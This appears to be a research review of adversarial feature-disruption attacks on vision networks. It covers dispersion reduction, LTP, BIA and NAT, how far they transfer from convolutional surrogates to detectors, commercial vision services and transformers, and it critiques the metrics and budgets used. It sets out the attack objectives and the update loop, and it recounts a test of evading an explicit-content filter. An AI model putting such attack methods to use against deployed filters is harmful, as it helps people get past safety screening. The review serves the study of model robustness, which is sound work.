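# How task-agnostic feature attacks fare against vision transformers and adversarially trained targets

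## How feature disruption attacks work and how their transfer is measured

A feature disruption attack makes a small change to an image to disturb the internal features that a neural network computes from it. The result is a kind of adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but leads a network to a wrong result. Most adversarial examples are made by comparing a classifier's output with the correct label and altering the pixels to increase the error. A feature disruption attack uses no label or measure of task error. It targets the features in the network's middle layers, on the theory that networks built for different tasks compute similar features there.

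If that theory holds, one perturbed image could defeat a classifier, an object detector and a text reader at once, and the attacker would not need to know which of them was running. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, reported that such perturbations degraded detectors, segmentation networks and Google's commercial vision service. However, they built the perturbations on convolutional classifiers, and the public detectors and segmentation networks they attacked were also convolutional. Other architectures, above all the vision transformer, have since become serious alternatives to convolutional networks. How the attacks fare against these architectures, and against networks hardened against perturbations, is direct evidence about why they worked on the original targets.

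### Surrogate, target and budget

The attacker has full access to one network, the surrogate, which is usually a public classifier. The target is the network that receives the perturbed image. The attacker never has the target's gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would change the network's output. Transfer is the success of a perturbation on a target other than its surrogate, and cross-task transfer is success on a target that performs a different task from the surrogate.

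Papers differ in how much the attacker knows about an "unknown target". Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, hide the target's architecture, weights and image pre-processing from the attacker but let the surrogate learn from the same training data, as most work on transfer does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, use a stricter setting. Their attacker has only ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and public classifiers trained on it, while the target may classify birds, cars or aircraft.

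The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. With a budget of 10, a pixel value of 120 can become any value from 110 to 130. Some papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and write the budget as a fraction, such as 8/255.

### Four kinds of network

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge or a texture, in the same way wherever the pattern occurs. The responses form a feature map, a grid with one number per filter (or channel) at each position. This built-in preference for local, repeated patterns is convolution's inductive bias. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which are families of convolutional networks, often serve as surrogates.

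The vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 by 224 pixel image yields 196 tokens. Self-attention layers then update every token with a weighted mix of all the tokens, so opposite corners of the image can affect each other from the first layer. Small fully connected networks between the attention layers process each token separately, and residual connections add each block's input to its output. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that a ViT has much less image-specific inductive bias than a convolutional network and must learn the spatial relations between patches from scratch.

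An MLP-Mixer (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) also works on patches but uses neither attention nor ordinary convolution. One type of layer applies a fully connected network within each patch, and another applies one across patches. Hybrid networks combine convolution with attention. Dosovitskiy and colleagues made theirs by feeding a transformer the feature map of a convolutional network instead of raw patches, but the term now covers various other designs. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) sorts 41 ImageNet networks into 16 convolutional, 7 transformer and 18 hybrid or efficient ones.

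### The attack loop

The basic attack treats each image separately and repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with a copy x′ of the clean image x, and pick a middle layer of the surrogate.
2. Run x′ through the surrogate as far as that layer and record the features, F(x′).
3. Reduce the features to a single score, J.
4. Follow the gradient of J back through the surrogate to the pixels, to find which way each pixel should move to improve the score.
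5. Move every pixel a small step that way.
6. Clip each pixel so that it stays within ε of its clean value and within the range 0 to 255.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The surrogate's weights stay fixed throughout. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, write the update in a general form that, with the clipping included, reads

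x′ ← clip( x′ + η · sign(∇J) ),

where η is the step size and ∇J the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function discards the size of each pixel's gradient and keeps its direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by η. To lower a score rather than raise it, the attacker subtracts the step. Lu and colleagues ran 100 rounds with a step size of 4 and a budget of 16. With sign steps of that size, a pixel that keeps moving one way hits the limit in four rounds, and the remaining rounds go into finding a better arrangement inside the budget.

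Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, give a reason why disrupting features should do more than changing the pixels directly. They point out that a larger perturbation in pixel space is more visible, whereas the change in the network's features can grow considerably without the image looking any different.

How well an attack transfers depends on which layer it disrupts. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann visualised the filters of several networks. Filters near the input respond to colours and edges, and disturbing them takes a large perturbation. Filters near the output respond to whole objects and are specific to the task, so an attack there works on the surrogate but transfers poorly. In the middle layers, they found textures that looked alike across architectures, datasets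 and tasks. Lu and colleagues also did the most damage by attacking the middle layers of VGG-16. All of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, so it is unclear whether the middle layers of transformers have similarly shared features.

Choosing which layer to attack can also rely on information from outside the surrogate. Nakka and Alahi observe that two of the main feature attacks needed at least one network besides the surrogate to find the best layer. Huang and colleagues avoid this by attacking each layer of the surrogate in turn, plotting how strongly each attack disturbs every layer, and choosing the latest layer whose attack still produces a peak.

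### Generators

Running a hundred rounds per image is slow. The alternative is to train a second network, a generator, that outputs the perturbed image in one pass. Nakka and Salzmann feed a training image to the surrogate and record its features. They then feed the same image to the generator, clip the output to the budget, and run the clipped image through the surrogate. The score compares the two sets of features, and its gradient is used to update the generator's weights. Zhang and colleagues train their generator for a single pass over ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. After training, perturbing a new image takes one run of the generator, followed by clipping.

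An iterative attack optimizes the pixels of one image, whereas generator training optimizes one set of weights for all images. One visible effect is that two well-known feature-based generators add nearly the same pattern to every image, as Nakka and Alahi found. When they examined one of these generators, trained against VGG-16, about 424 of the 512 channels in the attacked layer had barely changed, and the most disrupted channels all responded to similar circular textures. So an objective that covers a whole layer may disrupt only a small part of it.

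An attack's search method and the score it optimizes are separate choices, although Zhao and colleagues put generators in a category of their own, apart from iterative feature attacks. Naseer, Khan and colleagues train a generator on a label loss in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, while Nakka and Salzmann train one on features. An iterative feature attack differs from a generator trained on a label loss in both search method and score, so comparing the two cannot show which of these made the difference.

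### Three ways to score the features, and a label loss

Much of the work on feature disruption uses one of three objectives. Here, a denotes the clean features F(x), a′ the perturbed features F(x′), n the number of features and ā their average.

- Dispersion reduction, from Lu and colleagues: minimise std(a′), where std(a) = √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1) ).
- LTP, from Nakka and Salzmann: maximise the squared distance ‖a′ − a‖².
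- BIA, from Zhang and colleagues: minimise the cosine similarity (a′ · a) / (‖a′‖ ‖a‖).

Lu and colleagues expect a feature map with little variation to be useless to later layers, just as a photograph with its contrast turned down is hard to read. Their attack, dispersion reduction, uses a score that depends only on the perturbed features. LTP and BIA compare the perturbed features with the clean ones, LTP by distance and BIA by angle. An iterative attack with either of those scores must start from a small random perturbation, because the gradient is zero at the clean image. Dispersion reduction generally doesn't need one. Generators avoid the problem because even an untrained generator outputs something other than the clean image.

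A label-loss attack computes its loss from the surrogate network's final output. Usually the attacker maximises the cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the label y. Naseer and colleagues use a variant that compares the surrogate's class scores on the clean and perturbed images. Zhao and colleagues make the usual argument against such losses, that class information at the output is often specific to one model, while features from intermediate layers are more generic. A detector with a different list of categories, or a network that reads text, has no output that corresponds to the surrogate's classes.

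Label-loss attacks also disturb a model's features, because they have to pass through the middle layers to change the output. Harm to a detector from a feature attack therefore does not by itself show that the feature objective was responsible. Showing that requires a comparison in which a label-loss attack with the same surrogate, budget and search method does less harm.

### A worked example

Suppose the chosen layer has only four features, and an attack changes them from (4, 0, 0, 0) on the clean image to (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Their average stays at 1, while their standard deviation falls from 2 to 1. The distance between the clean and attacked features is √3, about 1.73. Their cosine similarity is 10 / (4√7), about 0.94, where 1 means no change of direction. If a later layer uses the first feature minus the second as evidence for some object, that evidence falls from 4 to 2.

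By the measure of dispersion, half the contrast has gone. By cosine similarity very little has happened. Some other changes to the same four features bring out how differently the objectives rank them:

| Features after the attack | Standard deviation | Squared distance | Cosine similarity | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0), clean | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 3 | 0.94 | 2 |
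| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| (5, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.94 | 4 |
| (0, 4, 0, 0) | 2 | 32 | 0 | −4 |

Halving every feature halves the read-out but does not change BIA's score. Adding 1 to every feature leaves the read-out unchanged, although the squared distance is larger than for the original attack. Shifting the response to the wrong filter does the most harm but leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so an attacker using dispersion reduction has no reason to prefer it. All of these scores are proxies for damage to a task. How good a proxy each one is depends on what the later layers do with the features, and the target's later layers are not the ones the attacker worked with.

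Lu and colleagues do offer an argument that reducing dispersion should hurt any task. Let a later read-out be a weighted sum of the features, y = w · a. A small step that lowers the standard deviation changes it by

Δy = −α · Cov(w, a) / std(a),

up to a constant factor, where α is the size of the step and Cov the covariance between weights and features. A read-out that responds strongly to an image has weights that line up with the features, so the covariance is positive and the read-out must fall. In the example the weights are (1, −1, 0, 0), the covariance is 4/3 and the standard deviation is 2. The attack corresponds to α = 3, which gives a drop of 2, as before. Nothing in the derivation refers to classification, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the attack is agnostic to tasks.

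The argument proves that the strong read-out falls, but not that a competing one overtakes it. The attack in the example pulls every feature halfway to the average, which halves every difference between features. Any competing read-out whose weights also sum to zero is halved too, so the winning class still wins. Changing the label requires something more, such as fixed offsets in the read-outs or non-linear layers further up. Detectors may be easier to attack because they commonly discard any object whose confidence falls below a cut-off, so shrinkage alone can be enough. The example also assumes that the attacker can set features at will, whereas in practice an attacker can reach only those that some permitted change of pixels produces.

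### Measures of success

Papers measure an attack's success on classifiers by fooling rate or misclassification rate, which are easy to confuse. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes under the perturbation. The misclassification rate is the share of perturbed images that the target labels wrongly, including those it already got wrong when clean. A perturbation that changes no predictions has a fooling rate of zero, but its misclassification rate equals the target's ordinary error rate. In results from Naseer and colleagues, random noise at a budget of 10 changed 18% of a ResNet-50's predicted labels, while 29% of the noisy images were labeled wrongly.

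The difference matters most for targets that make many mistakes on clean images. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) scores more than a hundred attacks by misclassification rate. A basic iterative label-loss attack built on ResNet-50 reaches 7.5% on a ViT and 39.7% on an adversarially trained network, one that learned from perturbed images in order to resist them. The adversarially trained network looks far weaker, probably because most of its 39.7% is error that was there before any attack. Adding momentum to the attack nearly doubles the ViT's rate but changes the other network's by less than one point.

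Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using only images that every target classifies correctly before the attack, 5,000 in total. They report accuracy after the attack, and subtracting it from 100% gives both the fooling rate and the misclassification rate, which are equal on these images. The drawback is that the images are easy for every target to classify, so they may also be harder to disturb. Li and colleagues also keep each target's normal resizing and cropping. In one test, this raised the targets' average accuracy on the same perturbed images from 86.2% to 87.8%, so papers that skip this step slightly overstate how well their attacks work.

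Detectors and segmentation models need other scores. The usual two are both based on intersection over union, which is the area shared by a prediction and the true answer divided by the total area they cover. A detected box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true box enough, often with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Ranking the boxes for one class by confidence gives a curve of precision (the share of boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of true objects found). The area under that curve is the average precision for that class, and averaging over all classes gives the mean average precision (mAP). Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and its score is the intersection over union averaged over all classes (mIoU). For both scores, a lower value after an attack means more damage.

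Both scores need true boxes or true pixel labels. When these were missing or did not match the target's categories, Lu and colleagues used the target's own output on the clean image as the reference, so every target starts with a perfect score. This relative score resembles a fooling rate because it measures how much the output changes. Ordinary mAP also reflects errors the target makes without an attack, so it means little unless the target's score on clean images is reported too.

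### Budgets and the noise control

Li and colleagues use a budget of 8. LTP, BIA and Nakka and Alahi use 10, while Lu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use 16. Nobody can compare success rates across these papers directly, because a larger budget lets nearly any perturbation do more harm, including one with no design in it at all. Naseer and colleagues tested this on ImageNet images. They set Gaussian noise beside a generator that had learned from comic-book images against a network for chest X-rays, and recorded these fooling rates:

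| Budget | VGG-19, noise | VGG-19, attack | ResNet-50, noise | ResNet-50, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% | 48.5% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| 16 | 33.8% | 67.8% | 25.8% | 51.8% |
| 32 | 61.1% | 87.9% | 47.2% | 71.9% |

Raising the budget from 10 to 16 adds 18 to 19 points to the same attack on the same networks, which is more than the margin by which many new methods beat old ones. Noise at a budget of 32 does better than the attack at 10. A fixed correction would not make results at different budgets comparable, because the gain from a larger budget depends on the attack and the target.

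Zhao and colleagues found that attacks under the same pixel limit differ greatly in how visible they are, and that almost all transfer attacks are more visible than a plain label-loss attack. Visibility can vary this much because the limit caps only the largest change to any pixel and does not otherwise restrict the pattern.

The noise columns also supply a baseline. On ResNet-50 at a budget of 10, noise alone achieves more than half of the attack's 33.7% fooling rate. A second generator, trained on X-ray images, reached 22.0%, four points above noise. These attacks are weak by design because their surrogate comes from another field, but weak effects are also expected when testing transfer to an unfamiliar architecture. Without a noise control, a 20% fooling rate on a transformer could mean that the features of a convolutional surrogate carry over, or only that the image got noisier.

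A random-noise control has to change pixels about as much as the attack does. Sign steps tend to push many pixels to the edge of the budget, while Gaussian noise clipped to the same limit may leave most pixels well inside it and so understate the effect random changes can have. Adding or subtracting the full ε at random for each pixel is a stricter test.

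## What the first cross-task experiments attacked

Dispersion reduction, an attack that evens out the features in a layer, contributed much to the idea that one small perturbation can damage several kinds of vision system. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack and tested it on four Google image services. Later that year, Lu and colleagues extended the tests to public detectors and segmentation networks in a longer paper, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020.

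As an explanation, Jia and colleagues hypothesised that the simple features early convolution layers detect are much the same in networks built for different tasks. Experiments on convolutional targets can support this hypothesis, but they cannot show whether it extends to networks without convolution.

### The public targets and their backbones

Lu and colleagues generated their perturbations using three ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, attacking one layer of each for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 16. They perturbed 5,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 each from COCO and PASCAL VOC, two collections of photographs with annotated objects. The targets were five detectors and two segmentation networks. Each target has a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a head, which turns those features into boxes or pixel labels.

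For comparison, they ran four label-loss attacks on the same surrogates. PGD is the plain iterative version. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also follows earlier gradients. DIM combines momentum with random transformations of the image, and TI-DIM also smooths the gradient so the perturbation depends less on exact position. The table compares dispersion reduction with TI-DIM, both run for 100 steps. Scores are mAP for detectors and mIoU for segmentation networks, averaged here over the three surrogates and the COCO and VOC images.

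| Target | Task | Backbone | Dispersion reduction | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Detection | DarkNet-53 | 32.3 | 30.2 |
| RetinaNet | Detection | ResNet-50 | 10.1 | 12.7 |
| SSD | Detection | MobileNet | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Mask R-CNN | Detection | ResNet-50 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| DeepLabv3 | Segmentation | ResNet-101 | 23.5 | 26.8 |
| FCN | Segmentation | ResNet-101 | 16.6 | 21.0 |

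DarkNet, ResNet and MobileNet are all convolutional. Five of the seven backbones are ResNets, the same family as one of the surrogates. Lu and colleagues list a third segmentation network, DeepLabv3Plus, which also has a ResNet-101 backbone, but they give no results for it.

Dispersion reduction does not seem to need a surrogate from the target's own family. Against Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, perturbations built on VGG-16 reduced mAP on COCO images to 2.5, and those built on ResNet-152 reduced it to 2.3, so the perturbations exploit something that VGG and ResNet share. Inception-v3 was a worse surrogate, leaving mAP at 8.3.

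Training history is one possible explanation, since a backbone that started from ImageNet weights might resemble an ImageNet classifier for that reason alone. In their appendix, Lu and colleagues name only COCO as the pretraining data for the detectors, and a subset of COCO with VOC's labels for the segmentation networks. They do not mention there how the backbones were initialised before that, so the appendix does not settle which ones started from ImageNet weights.

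### How much the feature objective adds

The headline result is an average of 12.8 mAP under dispersion reduction, against 16.7 under TI-DIM, the best label-loss attack on detectors. For segmentation, dispersion reduction left 20.0 mIoU and DIM, the best baseline there, left 25.9. But Lu and colleagues ran every label-loss attack twice, once with 20 smaller steps, as earlier work had done, and once with the 100 steps of size 4 that dispersion reduction used. The baseline averages pool both runs. Separating them gives these detection scores:

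| Attack | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.5 | 20.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 27.1 | 18.5 |
| DIM | 20.6 | 16.6 |
| TI-DIM | 18.7 | 14.7 |
| Dispersion reduction | – | 12.8 |

At equal effort, dispersion reduction's margin over TI-DIM shrinks from 3.9 points to about 2. In segmentation, the margin shrinks from 5.9 to 3.3 because DIM reaches 23.3 with 100 steps. Every label-loss attack gained at least 4 points from the longer run, so the search settings mattered more than the choice between dispersion reduction and the best label loss.

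In their list of contributions, Lu and colleagues also claim 52% lower mAP and 31% lower mIoU than the best baseline. Their pooled averages are 23% lower for both metrics, or 13% and 14% lower when both the attack and the baseline run for 100 steps. The averages for ImageNet images don't match the claimed figures either.

Label-loss attacks also transfer across tasks. When COCO images were attacked using VGG-16 and tested on YOLOv3, MI-FGSM with 100 steps reduced mAP to 19.0 and dispersion reduction reduced it to 19.8. With only 20 steps, MI-FGSM reduced it to 28.4, which would have made dispersion reduction look far better. The ImageNet results are easier to interpret because each target's output on the clean image counts as 100. On those images, dispersion reduction lowered the detectors' average score to 7.4 and TI-DIM with 100 steps lowered it to 9.5, even though TI-DIM maximises a classification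 error that is irrelevant to object detection.

The feature objective appears to help against most of these detectors. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues attacked RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and two versions of SSD, one with a MobileNet backbone and one with a ResNet-50, and varied the number of steps from 20 to 500. Dispersion reduction with 20 steps did more damage than any label-loss attack with 500, so more steps alone would not have closed the gap there. The exception is YOLOv3, which was not in that test. Dispersion reduction had the best result in 25 of 30 detection comparisons on COCO and VOC, and the other five were all on YOLOv3. YOLOv3 was also the hardest detector to damage on the ImageNet images. It differs from the others in its head and training as well as its DarkNet backbone, so the result cannot be attributed to any one of these. Still, it shows that the feature objective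 does not always have an advantage against convolutional targets.

None of these comparisons includes random noise at the same budget. Noise alone is very unlikely to produce scores as low as 2.5 mAP, but YOLOv3's scores are harder to judge. The COCO and VOC tables also omit the scores on clean images, so readers can compare the attacks but can't see how much each target's score dropped.

### Whether the damage comes from low-level features

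Jia and colleagues compared attacks on a shallow, a middle and a deep layer of two surrogates, using 1,000 ImageNet images. If the attack works by disturbing simple features that all vision networks need, it should work poorly when it targets a classifier's deep layers.

On VGG-16, attacking the middle layer usually did the most damage. It left RetinaNet with 18.3 mAP, compared with 31.8 for the shallow layer and 34.0 for the deep one. On ResNet-152, attacking the deep layer did the most damage to both detectors, leaving RetinaNet with 20.5 mAP, compared with 29.5 for the middle layer, and YOLOv3 with 38.5, compared with 41.6. Jia and colleagues nevertheless concluded that attacks on middle layers transfer best, and Lu and colleagues later attacked a middle layer of ResNet-152.

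Attacking middle layers works best against the detectors when the attack is crafted on VGG-16, but not when it is crafted on ResNet-152. Depth is an imperfect guide to how specialised a feature is, and residual connections can carry simple features into a network's deep layers. Even so, the results only partly support the claim that shared low-level features explain the transfer.

### The Google Cloud Vision test

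Jia and colleagues ran the commercial test in response to a practical threat. Someone posting pornographic images containing advertising links has to get past both an explicit-content filter and a text reader, without knowing how either works. The researchers attacked four Google services, using 100 images from each of three datasets: ImageNet for labelling and object detection, a collection of pornographic images for the explicit-content filter SafeSearch, and COCO-Text for reading text.

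With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the services scored as follows against their own output on the clean images:

| Service and measure | Dispersion reduction | MI-FGSM | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, accuracy | 23% | 41% | 39% |
| Objects, mAP | 32.9 | 42.6 | 36.5 |
| SafeSearch, accuracy | 35% | 62% | 57% |
| Text location, average precision | 20.9 | 38.2 | 29.9 |
| Words read correctly | 4.1% | 15.9% | 16.1% |

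With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, label accuracy fell to 25%. Dispersion reduction again did the most damage on every measure except text location, where DIM was slightly ahead. The most important practical finding of the early work is that an attacker who knew nothing about Google's models, and sent them no trial queries, could degrade all four services with a public classifier.

The ranking of the attacks is less certain. MI-FGSM and DIM ran for only 20 steps, the setting that had understated label-loss attacks on public detectors, and dispersion reduction used Adam instead of sign steps. These differences probably don't fully explain the gap of more than 20 points on SafeSearch, but they could explain all of the 3.6-point lead over DIM on object detection. With 100 images, a score of 23% also has a sampling margin of about 8 points either way.

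The test also did not quite reproduce the threat, because the text reader and the explicit-content filter were tested on different images. Their failure rates therefore do not measure how often one perturbed image would have evaded both.

The cloud results are weak evidence about architecture because Google did not disclose which models the services used. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer only in 2020, so Google's image models in 2019 were probably mostly convolutional. The services may also have shared a backbone, in which case the four successful attacks would be closer to a single success against one backbone with four heads. The test shows that attacks can transfer when the model, training data and pre-processing are unknown, but it does not show that they transfer beyond convolutional models.

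### Birds, aircraft and cars

A second line of work kept classification as the task but changed the subject matter. Zhang and colleagues trained generators on ImageNet and used them against classifiers that distinguish 200 kinds of bird, 100 kinds of aircraft or 196 kinds of car. For each subject, they attacked three networks with ResNet-50, SENet154 and SE-ResNet101 backbones. The last two are convolutional networks with squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale each channel according to its average response over the whole image.

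These experiments test the feature objective more cleanly than the detector study does. Zhang and colleagues compared their feature-based generator, BIA, with CDA, the label-loss generator of Naseer and colleagues, using the same generator architecture, training images, optimiser and budget of 10 for both. Averaged over the nine targets, accuracy was lower under BIA than under CDA with all four surrogates, so disrupting features did help when the search method was held fixed. The size of the benefit depended heavily on the surrogate, ranging from 5 points with VGG-19 to 33 with DenseNet-169.

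Nakka and Alahi repeated the test with VGG-16 as the surrogate and added LTP, the generator that maximises squared feature distance. Average accuracy fell from 90.8% on clean images to 70.7% under CDA, 50.9% under BIA and 50.1% under LTP. They also tried their own attack, NAT, which trains a separate generator for each channel and picks the most promising ones with the help of another network. With one attempt per image, NAT left 40.9%. Averaging their figures by backbone reveals a large difference between the targets:

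| Backbone | Clean | CDA | BIA | LTP | NAT, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.2% | 71.9% | 33.7% | 24.1% | 30.2% |
| SENet154 | 90.7% | 64.1% | 61.1% | 59.9% | 40.7% |
| SE-ResNet101 | 90.5% | 76.0% | 58.1% | 66.1% | 51.9% |

BIA and LTP gain most of their advantage on ResNet-50. On SENet154 they beat the label-loss generator by only 3 to 4 points. The two SE networks are also deeper than ResNet-50, so the squeeze-and-excitation blocks may not be the reason. Still, switching to another convolutional design removed most of the benefit of disrupting a whole layer. NAT kept a lead of more than 23 points over CDA on SENet154, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from what BIA and LTP disrupt and not from feature attacks in general. Nakka and Alahi warn that all these targets derive from ResNet, which may bias the results.

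Dispersion reduction did poorly in the same setting. When Zhang and colleagues ran it for 100 steps with a budget of 10, it barely harmed the bird, aircraft and car classifiers. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, their average accuracy fell from 90.9% on clean images to 86.3%, compared with 84.3% under PGD and 71.5% under DIM. On six ImageNet classifiers other than the surrogate, accuracy averaged 74.8% without an attack, 63.4% under dispersion reduction, 45.2% under PGD and 21.1% under DIM. Dispersion reduction from VGG-16 did more damage than both PGD and DIM only in the average over four datasets of small images, such as CIFAR-10.

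So the attack that did best on most detectors did worse than plain label-loss attacks on most classifiers. This fits the earlier argument that shrinking the features can be enough to make a detector miss an object but not to change a classifier's label. The lower budget may also have contributed. Jia and colleagues, with their usual budget of 16, had reported that dispersion reduction from VGG-16 left Inception-v3 with 28.7% accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues measured 69.2% for the same pair of networks. The optimiser also differed, and neither paper tests which difference was responsible.

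### The comparison nobody made

Together, these studies varied the task, the head, the categories and the kind of photograph, and perturbations from ImageNet classifiers still seriously damaged the targets' performance. But every public detector and segmentation network they attacked was convolutional, and so was every classifier of birds, aircraft or cars. A direct test of whether this mattered would change only the detector's backbone and keep its task, head and training images fixed, for example by attacking Faster R-CNN once with a ResNet and once with a vision transformer. Training each version both with and without ImageNet weights would separate the effect of architecture from that of inherited features. Transfer across tasks is well supported among convolutional networks, but without such a test, the claim that the attack would fool any vision model is an extrapolation.

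## How attacks built on convolutional networks fare against transformers and MLP-Mixers

The early studies never kept a detector's task fixed while changing its backbone. This comparison is much easier with image classifiers, because hundreds of networks trained on the same ImageNet labels are free to download. Nakka and Alahi attacked 41 of them, whereas earlier work on generators attacked about five. Their results measure how much of an attack's effect remains when the target does not rely on convolution, but not transfer between tasks, because surrogate and target both classify ImageNet photographs.

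### One surrogate and 41 targets

All the perturbations come from VGG-16 with a budget of 10, and the score is the fooling rate on 5,000 ImageNet images. BIA, LTP and NAT disrupt features in VGG-16's 18th layer. GAP and CDA use generators trained with a label-based loss. GAP maximises the cross-entropy directly, and CDA is a variant by Naseer and colleagues. Nakka and Alahi used the published generators for CDA, BIA and LTP but had to train GAP themselves. NAT gets one attempt per image in this comparison.

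| Attack | Objective | 16 convolutional targets | 7 transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | Label loss | 59.2% | 16.0% |
| CDA | Label loss | 60.9% | 17.9% |
| BIA | Features | 64.8% | 18.9% |
| LTP | Features | 71.5% | 15.5% |
| NAT | Features, one channel | 84.0% | 25.0% |

Every attack loses at least 43 points when the target is a transformer instead of a convolutional network. The two label-loss generators lose almost as much as BIA does, so most of the drop is not specific to attacking features. Any attack built on VGG-16 transfers badly to these seven networks.

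LTP's fooling rate drops more than those of the other older methods when the target is a transformer instead of a convolutional network. LTP has the highest rate of the group on convolutional targets, where it beats CDA by more than 10 points, and the lowest on transformers, just below GAP. Its transformer average is raised by DaViT, which it fools on 25.8% of images. Nakka and Alahi count DaViT as a transformer, but it contains some small convolutions. On the other six transformers, LTP averages about 14% and GAP 16%.

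LTP may do poorly on transformers because it behaves much like an attack on a single texture, one that transfers badly to them. It mostly disrupts channels that respond to circular textures, and Nakka and Alahi found that its pattern closely resembles the one from a NAT generator that attacks only channel 241. That generator's rate averages 67.6% on the convolutional targets and 14.6% on the transformers, close to LTP on both. On the base-sized ViT, ViT-B, the two score 11.5% and 11.7%. The explanation is incomplete, because BIA's pattern looks similar and BIA still does better than LTP on six of the seven transformers.

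NAT raises the transformer average to 25.0%, but unevenly. It reaches 30.5% on BeiT, where no older attack exceeds 17.1%. It does no better than BIA on the two plain ViTs. NAT changes ViT-B's label on 18.0% of images, compared with 19.2% for BIA, and the larger ViT-L's label on 18.1%, compared with 18.8%. The label-loss generators have similar rates on these two networks, between 16.8% and 18.1%.

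The four attacks are quite different but get nearly the same result, so their design may not matter much. Naseer and colleagues found that plain Gaussian noise with the same budget changed 18.1% of a ResNet-50's labels. A ViT may well withstand noise better than a ResNet-50, so the similarity to the attacks' 18% could be a coincidence. But Nakka and Alahi include no noise control, so it is unclear how much of that 18% comes from features that VGG-16 and a ViT share.

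Choosing a different channel does not make the attack work well against ViT-B either. Nakka and Alahi fully trained 40 generators, each for a different channel, and tested each on every target. The least effective generator against ResNet-152 still fooled it on 50.3% of images, while the most effective against ViT-B fooled it on only 22.6%.

NAT benefits slightly from how Nakka and Alahi chose which channels to attack. They briefly trained 512 generators and ranked them by their success on DenseNet-121, which is also one of the 16 convolutional targets. An attacker with only VGG-16 would have ranked channel 329 first. The generator for that channel averages 78.1% on the convolutional targets and 25.9% on the transformers, so using DenseNet-121 to choose channels raises the convolutional average by about six points but doesn't raise the transformer average.

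### What 40 attempts measure

NAT's fooling rate on transformers rises to 44.9% after 10 attempts per image and 53.5% after 40. Each attempt uses a different generator, and an image counts as fooled if any of them changes its label. The rate therefore cannot fall as attempts are added, and it measures the combined success of a set of perturbations rather than of any single one. No individual generator exceeds 41.2% on any of the seven transformers.

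The 40 generators each fool ViT-B on an average of 15.8% of images. At least one succeeds on 43.8% of images, and the rest withstand all 40 perturbations. If the generators succeeded independently, together they would fool ViT-B on nearly every image. The actual total is less than half of that, so the generators must largely be fooling ViT-B on the same images.

NAT's 53.5% allows 40 attempts, so it isn't comparable with the rates of the older attacks, which had one attempt each. Even with random noise, 40 patterns would succeed more often than one. The 53.5% is relevant to an attacker who can submit an image 40 times and see each response. An attacker who can send only one image to an unknown transformer succeeds about 25% of the time.

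### MLP-Mixer and ConvMixer

MLP-Mixer processes image patches without attention or ordinary convolution, which helps separate the effect of attention from that of the other differences between transformers and convolutional networks. The five attacks fool it on 24.6% (GAP) to 32.4% (NAT) of images. Each rate is far below that attack's average against convolutional networks, so a network can be much less vulnerable than they are without using attention. Under all five attacks, MLP-Mixer is slightly easier to fool than any of the seven transformers. This could mean that attention adds some protection, but MLP-Mixer also labels only 77.0% of the clean images correctly, compared with 80.0% to 85.7% for the transformers. Its lower accuracy could contribute to the gap because changing one wrong label to another counts as a successful attack.

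ConvMixer also cuts the image into patches but uses convolution to combine information across them. NAT fools it on 76.1% of images, compared with 32.4% for MLP-Mixer, so patches alone offer little protection. Lower accuracy does not explain the difference, since ConvMixer is the more accurate of the two, at 80.8%.

The gap depends heavily on the attack. CDA's rates for the two networks differ by about 21 points and LTP's by 20, but BIA's differ by fewer than 5. The networks also have different patch sizes and training histories. Comparing them gives good evidence that convolution makes a target easier to attack from VGG-16, but doesn't show how much easier.

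### Hybrids and the cases that do not fit

If convolution is what makes a target vulnerable, networks that combine convolution with attention should fall somewhere in between. Several of them do:

| Target | Design | Clean accuracy | LTP | NAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT | Mostly convolution, with some attention | 79.1% | 81.8% | 92.1% |
| Visformer | Convolution first, attention later | 82.2% | 44.6% | 71.1% |
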